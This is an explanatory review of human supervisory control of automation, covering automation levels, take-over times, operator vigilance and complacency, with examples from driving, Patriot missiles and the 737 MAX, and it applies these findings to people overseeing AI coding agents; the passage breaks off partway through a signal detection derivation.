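# Human supervisory control of automation: reaction times, loss of awareness out of the loop, and what they predict for overseers of AI agents

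## Supervisory control and the three positions of the human

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person sets its goals, watches its progress and steps in when needed. Airline pilots work this way for much of a flight, as do operators in nuclear power plants, crews of air defence batteries, and drivers whose cars steer and brake for them. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and machines work together, have examined supervisory control since the 1970s. Much of their work concerns how quickly people step in and how well they understand the situation by the time they try. The same questions now arise for people who oversee AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser.

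The usual definition of supervisory control comes from an engineering report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), on a workshop of nine specialists convened in Florida in 1983 by a committee of the US National Research Council. Under this definition, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, monitor it, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop. A control loop is a repeating cycle of sensing the state of something, comparing it with the goal and acting to reduce the difference. Under manual control, a person closes that loop instead. The specialists compared the computer's role to that of a knowledgeable member of staff.

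### What the supervisor does

Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who chaired the workshop, broke the supervisor's job into functions. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), his essay on the years from 1940 to 1985, describes a supervisor who plans, teaches the plan to the machine as a program, monitors the program as it runs, detects and diagnoses failures, takes over when necessary and learns from experience. Grouping detection and diagnosis with monitoring gives five functions: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning.

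Flying an airliner on autopilot involves all five. Before departure the crew plan the route, the cruising altitude and the reserve fuel. They then teach the plan to the aircraft by typing it into the flight management computer, which steers the autopilot along a stored route. With the autopilot on, they monitor the flight by comparing the instruments with what they expect to see and working out the cause of any mismatch. They intervene by entering a new instruction or by disconnecting the autopilot and flying by hand. Afterwards they learn from the flight, perhaps that the descent into this airport has to start earlier, and use the lesson in the next plan.

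These functions take very different amounts of time. The crew can plan and teach at the gate, with time to check each other's work. Monitoring lasts much longer. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, mentions aircraft operators who recognise only three levels of cockpit automation: flying by hand, using the autopilot with flight guidance for short periods, and leaving the autopilot and flight management computer on for hours at a time. At the end of those hours, the pilot may have to intervene within seconds, relying only on what they have kept in mind from monitoring.

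Sheridan compared supervising a robot to supervising a human subordinate, who also receives goals and constraints and works out the details alone. For the robots he had in mind, supervisors wrote the constraints as rules of the form "if this pattern, then this action". The comparison is therefore limited, because a competent subordinate will ask when a situation looks odd, while such a robot would stop only for oddities that someone had thought to include in the rules.

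### Ten levels of automation

Supervisory control covers a wide range of arrangements, from a computer that only lists options to one that acts and never reports. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) put that range on a ten-point scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and mechanical arms, but engineers in many other fields adopted the scale. The table follows the later wording in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which Gawron reprints. The right-hand column gives the consequence of each level for the person.

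| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Make every decision and carry it out |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choose one and act |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose one and act |
| 4 | Suggests a single option | Accept or reject it, and act |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approve or refuse |
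| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Object in time, or let it happen |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Deal with the result |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Think to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Make do with whatever it reports |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the supervisor doesn't respond, perhaps because they have walked away or have too many other things to deal with. At level 5 the machine waits, while at level 6 it goes ahead once the time limit expires. Human factors researchers call the first arrangement management by consent and the second management by exception. From level 7 upwards, the person has no chance to prevent the action and is at most notified of it, though they can still repair the damage or prevent the next action.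 Levels 7 to 9 differ only in how the person is informed.

Other scales have a boundary in the same place. Gawron describes Endsley and Kiris's five-step scale from 1995, in which "consensual" automation acts once the person agrees and "monitored" automation acts unless the person vetoes the action.

A single level describes real equipment poorly, though. An autopilot moves the control surfaces without anyone approving each movement, so the aircraft operates at level 7 or above for that task. The crew of the same aircraft may have to confirm any change of route before the aircraft follows it, which is level 5. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

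### Four stages of a task

Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this problem by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The ten levels in the table properly describe only the third stage, selecting a decision.

When a storm lies across an airliner's route, radar detects it (acquisition). A computer projects the storm's path against the aircraft's and calculates how much fuel a detour would use (analysis). The crew or a computer picks a detour (selection), and the autopilot flies it (implementation). An airline could fully automate every stage except selection and leave that to the crew. Most people would call that cockpit highly automated, but the crew would still make the key decision.

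Operators who make the final choice depend on the information they get from the earlier stages. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a draft chapter on military command by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One gave operators detailed data on the missiles and the missions' requirements, with some simple filtering, which the chapter places at level 2. The other showed the same information more graphically and added a search algorithm that narrowed the choices, which is level 3. In preliminary trials, military personnel generally agreed that the detailed display made for too much work, but they also felt that the graphical one left out detail they needed to understand the problem completely. These are opinions, and the chapter gives no measure of how good the resulting decisions were. Operators made the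 final choice with both displays, but they had less detail to base it on with the graphical one.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the supervisor as in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, trace one of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" to a 1972 US patent for automated aircraft control, in which the controller "could be left out of the loop", with no further definition. Different fields have since defined the phrase differently.

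Weapons policy defines the human's position by what the person has authority to do. In a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, Bonnie Docherty put a human in the loop if a person must start the weapon's action, on the loop if a person may abort it, and out of the loop if no human is involved. A lawyer could determine which position applies by reading the operating rules, without knowing whether the person who can abort is alert.

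Merat and colleagues, sixteen authors from universities, research institutes, government and car makers in Europe, North America and Japan, report that they began with fundamental differences over what "the loop" was. They settled on two criteria, physical control of the vehicle and monitoring of the situation. A driver in the loop has physical control and is monitoring. A driver on the loop has handed physical control to the car but is still monitoring. A driver out of the loop is not monitoring, and this includes someone who is steering by hand with their mind elsewhere.

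Monitoring, in this definition, requires the driver to watch the road and understand the situation, including what the automation is doing and how things will develop. This is close to what psychologists call situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, comprehending it and anticipating what comes next. Merat and colleagues also treat the three positions as regions of a continuum, since a car can steer while still pushing back against the driver's hands on the wheel, which keeps the driver partly involved.

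The same person can be in the loop under one usage and out of it under the other. An officer who must approve every missile launch, and approves each one without looking at the screen, is in the loop by the weapons test but out of it by the driving test, carried over from cars. An officer who studies each launch carefully is in the loop by the weapons test but only on the loop by the driving test, because the machine still does the physical work. An assurance that a system has a human in the loop is therefore not very informative unless one knows which test the speaker applied.

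Whether a person is in the loop also depends on which loop is meant. Merat and colleagues describe driving as three nested control loops. The innermost covers steering and speed, over milliseconds to seconds. The middle one covers manoeuvres such as lane changes, over seconds to minutes, and the outermost covers navigation, over minutes to hours. An airline pilot who has handed the innermost loop to the autopilot may still be fully engaged in the outermost.

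The definitions used here borrow from both fields. A human is in the loop when the machine cannot complete an action until a person acts or approves. A human is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when nobody is following the process closely enough to intervene in time, even if someone has the formal authority to do so.

### Formal and actual position

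Under those definitions, a person's formal position can differ from their actual one. The rules and the interface set the formal position, for example by allowing an operator to veto an action or by requiring the operator's approval. The actual position depends on what the person knows at the moment and how much time is left. An operator who can veto actions but is not following events is formally on the loop but actually out of it.

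Operators of the Patriot, an American air defence missile system, were in roughly this situation in 2003. As Cummings and colleagues describe it, the system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve a launch, and an automatic mode, in which the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. Crews typically left it in automatic. That spring Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18. The radar was known to produce false targets when batteries stood close together, and Cummings and colleagues judge 15 seconds too short to both identify a false target and establish whether an aircraft is friendly. After the investigations the US Army acknowledged that operators commonly lost awareness of the aircraft they were tracking, so they often lacked the knowledge to use their veto. Accident records like this cannot separate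 the effect of the operators' loss of awareness from the effects of the short window, the faulty radar picture and the training, for which the Army admitted it had no standard.

The same gap exists in driving between what the manufacturer specifies and what drivers do. Merat and colleagues say that manufacturers have the right and the duty to specify how much monitoring a feature requires, and that human factors scientists should find out whether drivers comply. When drivers don't, the fault may lie with the manual, the marketing, the design of the controls or the drivers' own misunderstanding of what the car can do. Some features deliberately put drivers out of the loop and require them only to respond to a request to take over, so drivers who look away are breaking no rule. Merat and colleagues suspect that these drivers may in practice have to keep monitoring to be ready for the request,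 which would mean that their formal position was set wrongly.

A design document shows the human's formal position, but the actual position has to be measured. Merat and colleagues propose two kinds of measure: how the driver handles the vehicle during automation or just after it, and signs of monitoring, such as where the driver looks. By the first kind, a driver counts as out of the loop if they respond worse to an impending collision than they would have in manual driving, for instance by braking later.

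The ten-level scale classifies formal positions, which accounts for much of the criticism it has drawn. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that such scales concentrate on who decides and who acts, while the failures that critics point to (lost awareness, a changed context, misplaced trust) are mostly failures to understand the situation. That seems right, but formal position still matters because it limits how much control an operator can have. Even the most attentive operator cannot prevent an action they hear about only afterwards, and a machine that has to wait for approval will still wait if the operator has fallen asleep.

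This vocabulary also fits AI agents fairly well. A programmer who hands a job to a coding agent plans the work, teaches the agent by describing the job in ordinary language, watches it edit files and run commands, interrupts if it goes astray, and writes a better description next time. Before certain actions, an agent may stop and display a permission prompt, which asks the programmer to approve that one action. This corresponds to level 5 and puts the programmer formally in the loop. A programmer who turns the prompts off and watches the output instead is formally on the loop, often with no fixed interval in which to object. Whether they actually hold either position depends on whether they understand what they are looking at, and Manheim and Homewood are pessimistic about this. They argue that even developers actively working on a complex system often don't understand what a change to its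 code will do, so watching an AI system make such changes in real time is not meaningful oversight, although tests or formal proofs can still check the result. They also warn that a person whose job is to approve what a computer has already settled provides only the appearance of oversight. Their argument rests on a review of the literature and includes no measurements of people answering prompts.

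## How long a human intervention takes

A 15-second veto, like the one Patriot operators had, is only useful to someone who can complete an intervention in 15 seconds. An intervention has five steps: the person notices that something is wrong, understands what it is, chooses a response and carries it out, and the machine responds. Intervention time runs from the first sign of trouble until the action takes effect. Most published measurements cover only part of this time, because researchers usually stop timing when the person first moves a control.

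### The five steps

Suppose a driver is writing a message on her phone while her car steers itself along a motorway, and the car sounds a tone because a lorry has stopped ahead. She hears the tone, looks up, sees that her lane is blocked, checks whether the next one is free, and decides to brake rather than swerve. Then she puts down the phone, returns her hands and feet to the controls, and presses the brake pedal. If the car is travelling at 120 km/h, or 33 metres per second, when she brakes, it still needs several seconds to stop.

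The steps overlap because a driver can reach for the wheel while still working out what has happened. Researchers therefore time events they can observe, such as the first glance at the road, the return of the hands to the wheel, and the first braking or steering input. They can't directly observe the driver understanding the situation and choosing a response between those events, and field data rarely separate the two.

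Laboratory psychologists have isolated the choosing step, though. The Hick-Hyman law takes its name from William Hick and Ray Hyman, who in the early 1950s timed people responding to one of several possible signals, each with its own correct response. Average response time rose in a straight line with the uncertainty about which signal would come:

T = a + b × H, where H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of signal i, H is the uncertainty in bits, a is the time that seeing and moving take regardless of the choice, and b is the extra time per bit. With n equally likely signals, H is log₂ n, so each doubling of the number of options adds the same amount of time. For example, if a were 0.2 seconds and b were 0.15 seconds per bit, a choice between two options would take 0.35 seconds and a choice among eight would take 0.65 seconds.

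These numbers are small, and they apply only to people who already know every possible signal and the right response to each. A supervisor who faces an unfamiliar failure first has to work out what the options are, and the law's formula doesn't include that time. The law still accounts for people's slower responses to improbable signals, which include most of the failures a supervisor waits for.

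### Take-over times in driving

Driving researchers usually measure take-over time, which runs from a request to take over, or the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 mean take-over times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

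At the fast end of that range, participants in one experiment braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest experiment, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they took over about 20 seconds into it.

To find out what causes the differences, Zhang and colleagues first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment. The table gives the average change in mean take-over time for each comparison. The last five rows are less certain because each is based on five or fewer studies.

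| Comparison | Change in mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Any take-over request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Visual task with the hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Sound instead of a visual-only request | −1.41 s |
| Vibration instead of a visual-only request | −1.41 s |
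| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s |

The time budget, which is the time available before an intervention would come too late, has the most important effect for interpreting all the others. Drivers took longer to take over when they had more time. Across studies, the mean take-over time was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations of low urgency. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from earlier research on braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. A driver who has time checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before taking the controls. Some of the slow averages therefore reflect drivers being careful, and an average take-over time is a poor estimate of the least time people need.

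The same distinction may explain two odd results. Age made no consistent difference, although simple reactions slow with age. And drivers who had to choose between braking and steering were quicker on average (2.66 seconds) than drivers who only had to hold their lane on a straight road (3.43 seconds), which seems to contradict the Hick-Hyman law. This is probably because experimenters tended to put the harder decisions into the more urgent scenarios.

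Drivers took about a second longer on their first take-over than on later ones. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same participants went through more than one condition, so many of the recorded take-overs were not a driver's first. The averages therefore understate the time needed outside the laboratory, where a failure may be the first a supervisor has ever had to handle.

Nearly all the studies in the meta-analysis used driving simulators, where a slow response hurts nobody. Zhang and colleagues think that simulators are more reliable on the direction of an effect than on the exact number of seconds. The averages are also too low because they exclude participants who never responded. Finally, the meta-analysis covers the speed of responses but not their quality.

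Data from real cars suggest that take-over times on the road do differ from those in simulators. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) recalculated figures on 1,143 take-overs reported by four vehicle manufacturers and got an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis. The manufacturers' means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Professional test drivers are usually there to watch for trouble, so their times probably describe attentive supervisors rather than someone writing a message. The data therefore don't show that ordinary drivers are faster on the road than in a simulator.

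### Why the slowest responses matter most

If a designer gives drivers exactly the average take-over time, a large share of them will take over too late. Safety depends on how often an intervention takes longer than the time allowed, which depends on the spread of the times as well as their average. The distribution has a long tail on the slow side, because nobody can respond in less than a few tenths of a second, but a distracted or confused person can take many times the average.

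A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has roughly this shape. As an illustration, suppose intervention times have a mean m of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation s of 1.2 seconds. This value of s is reasonable because the standard deviations between drivers in the individual experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate run from 0.80 to 1.84 seconds. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds that Zhang and colleagues give would be the wrong one to use, because it describes differences between the averages of experimental conditions.

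The two parameters of the lognormal follow from the mean and standard deviation:

- σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) = ln(1 + 1.44/7.29) ≈ 0.180, so σ ≈ 0.425
- μ = ln(m) − σ²/2 ≈ 0.993 − 0.090 = 0.903

A budget of 5 seconds, nearly twice the average intervention time, then lies (ln 5 − 0.903)/0.425 ≈ 1.66 standard deviations above the centre of the bell curve, so about 5% of interventions take longer. Someone who has to intervene twenty times has a 63% chance of being late at least once, if the interventions are independent.

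Extending the budget to 7 seconds reduces misses to about 0.7%, or one in 140. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give one in several thousand, so ignoring the long tail makes a budget of this length look much safer than it is.

Conditions that slow people down on average also tend to make their take-over times more variable. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean take-over time of a condition and its standard deviation. Holding a phone adds 1.33 seconds to the mean. If the supervisor in the example is holding one and the standard deviation grows in proportion, the share of interventions that miss the 5-second budget rises from 5% to about 24%.

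The calculation shouldn't be extended much further into the tail. Crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and a curve fitted to alert volunteers' response times can't predict how common those are. If one person in fifty never responds, allowing more time won't bring the misses below 2%.

### From first input to regained control

The example so far treated 2.7 seconds as the whole intervention time. If it is only the time to the first input, as in most driving studies, the result is much worse. Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h is 5 seconds, or about 167 metres, away from a stationary lorry. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 69 metres to stop, so the driver must brake within 2.9 seconds to avoid a collision by braking alone. Under the same lognormal distribution, about 35% of drivers would brake later than that, though some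 of them could still swerve.

Liang and colleagues call the missing part the take-over buffer: the time that a designer adds on top of the predicted take-over time, so that

time budget = take-over time + take-over buffer.

In their preprint of the same review, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) match the buffer to the parts of a take-over set out in the international standard ISO 21959. The buffer covers the driver's manoeuvre after the first input and any time left afterwards. It must also allow for prediction errors, because the alarm has to be timed before anyone can know how slow this particular driver will be.

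To estimate how long the buffer should be, the review subtracted the take-over time observed in each of ten studies from the time budget that study recommended. The buffer, which follows the first input, averaged 6.00 seconds, more than twice the average take-over time of 2.65 seconds. One set of experiments in the review compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset rate.

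The figure of 6 seconds is rough. The ten studies used different speeds, scenarios and criteria for a good take-over, and their recommended budgets ran from 7 to 15 seconds. In eight of the ten, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one the researchers had tried. Those studies can show that a short budget was too short, but they provide little evidence of where extra time stops helping. Liang and colleagues argue that there is such a limit, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

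Measurements of what drivers know and do after taking over also support a long buffer. Experiments with distracted drivers commonly give them 7 seconds to take over, but according to Liang and colleagues, the 2013 study that made this interval popular found that drivers still had low situation awareness. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed people short animated traffic scenes and asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road. Their placements stopped improving once the clips lasted somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, but their estimates of the other cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds, the longest clip. The participants only had to watch, so a driver who is also steering may need longer.

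Steering takes even longer to settle. In *Transition to manual* (2014), a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off before they held the car steadily in its lane. If it had switched off because they were looking away from the road, their gaze also wandered for some time afterwards. A driver who only has to stop the car can do so while still disoriented, but one who has to choose a gap in traffic three seconds after taking over may not yet fully know who is around them and how fast they are moving.

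A quick first input can be a bad sign. Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis reviewed 51 studies of take-overs. According to a summary by NRSO, the road safety observatory of the National Technical University of Athens, they found that shorter take-over times were associated with harder braking and swerving, more weaving in the lane and a moderate increase in crashes. This is a correlation, and emergencies could cause both the haste and the crashes. Still, designers who aim only for speed could encourage rushed responses.

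Far fewer studies report these outcomes than report speed. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) selected 36 simulator papers for *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*. All 36 reported take-over times, but only eight reported how often the drivers crashed.

### Time margins in nuclear power plants

Nuclear engineers deal with the same problem on a scale of minutes, and they start from the time the plant allows rather than the time people usually take. The US standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets the minimum time that designers must allow operators for safety-related actions. If an accident would leave less time than this, the designers have to automate the action, even if a fast crew could complete it in time.

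Under NUREG-1852 (2007), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on actions that operators perform by hand during a fire, the time available for an action must exceed the time required, with a margin. The time available is how long the plant has before it suffers the damage that the action is meant to prevent, and engineers calculate it from the physics of the plant. The time required covers everything the crew must do, from detecting and diagnosing the problem to reaching the equipment, operating it and confirming that the action worked. The plant's owner has to demonstrate the time required with real crews.

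Suppose a pump will fail 30 minutes after a fire begins. In a demonstration, the crew spend 3 minutes detecting the problem, 5 diagnosing it, 6 walking to a valve, 3 turning it and 1 checking that water is flowing. The time required is 18 minutes, which leaves a margin of 12. The margin allows for conditions the demonstration left out, such as smoke in the corridor or an injured colleague, and for the possibility of a slower crew.

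This procedure improves on a budget based on average take-over times in two ways. It counts the time until the crew have confirmed the effect, and its margin shows the uncertainty that a single assumed response time would hide. Choosing the size of the margin still takes judgement, since few plants have enough crews or fires to measure the slowest responses directly.

### The 737 MAX response assumptions

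Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX relied on an assumed pilot response. MCAS, a flight control function on the aircraft, moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

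According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing's risk assessment assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, act immediately to counter it, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", the second lowest of four levels. This classification determined how strict the system's safety requirements had to be.

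The NTSB report does not define "immediately" in seconds. According to the House Transportation Committee (2020), federal guidelines assume pilots will respond to this condition within four seconds. The committee found that in a Boeing simulator in 2012, one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault, and called the result "catastrophic". Fortune (2020) quotes a 2012 internal email in which an employee remarked that "the reaction time was long" and asked whether the risk rating should go up. Boeing nevertheless later concluded that crews would typically respond within four seconds.

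The professional test pilot took more than twice the assumed time to respond. One slow response doesn't establish how long pilots in general take, but it was a good reason to measure more of them before relying on the assumption. Boeing's assumption followed accepted certification standards, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. A typical response time had become the time limit, with no visible margin for slower crews.

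The NTSB mainly criticised the conditions of Boeing's tests. Boeing simulated the stabiliser movement that MCAS would command, but not the sensor failure that triggered it. The test pilots felt the control column grow heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. The accident crews also had a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so they had to work out which problem to deal with first. Boeing had tested the response to a single clear signal, which required much less diagnosis.

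The flight recorders also show that a first input can counter an automated action without preventing it from happening again. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds, and the captain began to counter it with his trim switches about three seconds after it stopped, roughly twelve seconds after the movement began. He may have been pulling on the column before that. Five seconds after he released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times in six minutes, and the crew countered it each time, though not fully at the end.

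A pair of cutout switches would have disconnected the stabiliser motor. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault, used the switches after several rounds of this, and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also took this correct action, but too late for it to work in the time they had left. The nose was already so far out of trim that, according to Aviation Week, the force of the air made the manual trim wheel hard to turn. They switched the motor back on to get the nose up, and MCAS activated again.

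The NTSB recommended that manufacturers reassess every hazard for which they had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, this time considering all the alerts that could accompany the failure. It also asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to develop methods for checking such assumptions. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already noted in 2002 that the existing methods for judging human error were unsatisfactory.

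## Why people watching reliable automation miss its failures

The 737 MAX crews had plenty of warnings that something was wrong, but automation can also fail without triggering any. Supervisors then can't intervene until they notice the failure themselves, and they often miss it even when the evidence is on the screen in front of them. Researchers have proposed three explanations: people may become less alert the longer they watch, they may check the automation less often than they should, or they may be responding sensibly to how rare failures are. Most of the experiments fit more than one of these explanations.

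### Declining vigilance

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied the loss of alertness for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know how long a radar operator could usefully watch a screen. In the experiment he published in 1948, a pointer moved around a blank clock face in equal steps, one per second. Twelve times each half hour, at irregular moments, it jumped two steps instead of one. Participants watched for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump.

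They caught roughly 85% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about three quarters in each half hour after that. The jumps were as easy to see at the end as at the start, so the watchers must have changed. Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. Accuracy fell by about ten percentage points after 30 minutes, so "plummeted", the word used in a popular article quoted by Davies (2016), in *vigilance decrement*, is too strong. According to the same article, newer versions of the experiment found similar declines after only 15 minutes.

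Psychologists still disagree about why people watching reliable automation miss its failures. One explanation, the underload account, is that watching for rare signals is so monotonous that attention drifts. Another, the resource account, is that watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than the watcher can restore them. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews defended the resource account in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008). They pointed out that people rate these tasks as demanding, and that detection falls faster when the signals are harder to tell apart from the background. The dispute matters to designers because it affects whether they should give watchers more to do, to relieve boredom, or less, to prevent exhaustion.

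Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. If that is right, selection and training cannot produce a supervisor who never lapses. The lapses need not be large, however. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, researchers fitted a model to people's decisions and found that mental lapses became more common over time and that people, when guessing, became less inclined to say a signal was present. Random noise in their judgements also fell, which offset part of the damage, and the overall effect on their responses was modest.

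Someone who has seen very few signals has good reason to guess "no" when in doubt, so the change in guessing may not reflect a loss of alertness. Part of what experimenters record as declining vigilance may be people learning how rare the signals are.

### Complacency

Complacency here means checking automation less often than its reliability warrants, a definition chosen because experimenters need something they can observe. In everyday speech the word refers to an attitude, as it did in early aviation usage. In the 1970s, NASA's reporting system for aircraft incidents defined it as self-satisfaction based on an unjustified assumption that all is well.

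The best-known evidence is Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). In two experiments, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation. They tracked a target with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while automation monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting malfunctions the automation missed than those with alternating reliability.

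*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on an experiment of this design with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions, each a shift in the pointer of one of four meters. When the automation detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the fault cleared. The highly reliable automation missed two of the 16 malfunctions, and the less reliable version missed seven.

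The participants with varying reliability soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions left to them, while detection in the constant group stayed low. Both groups watched for the same length of time, so declining vigilance alone can't explain the gap. Rarity doesn't explain it either, because both groups had to catch an average of about four and a half malfunctions per block. Within the constant group, people who had seven malfunctions to catch did no better than people who had two, although each subgroup probably had only about six members, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

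The 1992 report explains the result using the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and then stop questioning it. Automation that always behaves the same way would encourage such a view, whereas automation that changes every ten minutes would prevent it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure the participants' views.

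Participants who neglected the gauges were partly doing as asked. The experimenters told everyone to focus on tracking and fuel, but also said that the automation was imperfect and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. In the 1993 experiments, people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. So people could see the malfunctions, and missed them mainly when other work competed for their attention.

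Two failures in ten minutes is still far more than most supervisors see. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman therefore had the automation fail once in a 30-minute session, during either the first or the last ten minutes. Among participants who did the tracking, fuel management and engine monitoring together, more caught an early failure than a late one. The same was true of a group that did a simple visual vigilance task. Participants who only monitored the engine instruments did equally well early and late.

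Neither account of vigilance easily explains the whole pattern. Boredom could explain the decline in the simple task, but hardly the one in the group that had three jobs to do. If exhausted resources caused that group's decline, it is hard to see why the simple task also produced one when monitoring the instruments alone did not. Perhaps both mechanisms exist and different tasks trigger them. The experiment does show that people miss failures even when there is only one, which is closer to real supervision than Mackworth's repeated double jumps.

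### How often an ideal monitor would look

We can call someone complacent only if we know how often they should have looked. In the 1960s, the American engineer and psychologist John Senders found a way to calculate this. He applied a theorem from communication engineering that a signal whose fastest fluctuation is W cycles per second can be reconstructed from 2W samples per second. A dial that fluctuates at up to 0.1 cycles per second therefore needs a glance every five seconds, and one ten times slower needs a glance every 50 seconds. Senders had observers watch several dials whose pointers fluctuated at different speeds. They looked more often at the faster dials, but they looked at slow dials more than the theorem required and at fast ones less.

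In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used this approach to criticize the complacency experiments, arguing that missing a failure does not prove complacency. A person with several things to watch has to leave each of them unobserved for a while, and an ideal monitor would look least often at the most reliable source. Even an ideal monitor would therefore miss some failures. Researchers can only diagnose complacency by comparing how often a person looks with how often an ideal monitor would, and detection rates alone don't provide that comparison.

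In the flight simulation, each fault lasted ten seconds. A participant who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds and spent the rest of the time on tracking and fuel would catch only a third of the faults, even if every glance were perfectly accurate. Whether 30 seconds is too long between glances depends on how much an extra glance would hurt their performance on the other two tasks.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), Bagheri and Jamieson calculated the ideal monitoring strategy for a flight simulation of this kind and applied it to existing data. Their results don't fully support either side. The best strategy for checking the gauges was the same at any level of reliability, so in this task the rarity of automation failures didn't justify neglecting them. People with constant, highly reliable automation did fall short of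 the ideal strategy. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson consider inconsistent with complacency, because complacency should grow as people come to trust the machine.

### What rarity does to detection

Even a supervisor who looks at every case will miss most faults if they are rare enough and the evidence is ambiguous. This follows from signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, in which each case looks more or less suspicious to the supervisor. Faulty cases look more suspicious on average, but the impressions vary along a bell curve, so some fault-free cases look more suspicious than some faulty ones. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the averages for faulty and fault-free cases, measured in standard deviations.

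The supervisor has to set a threshold for reporting a fault. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, they should report one only when the impression is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty case as from a sound one, where

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

and p is the share of cases that are faulty. The share of faults that this ideal observer catches is

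catch rate = Φ(d'/2 − ln β / d')

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

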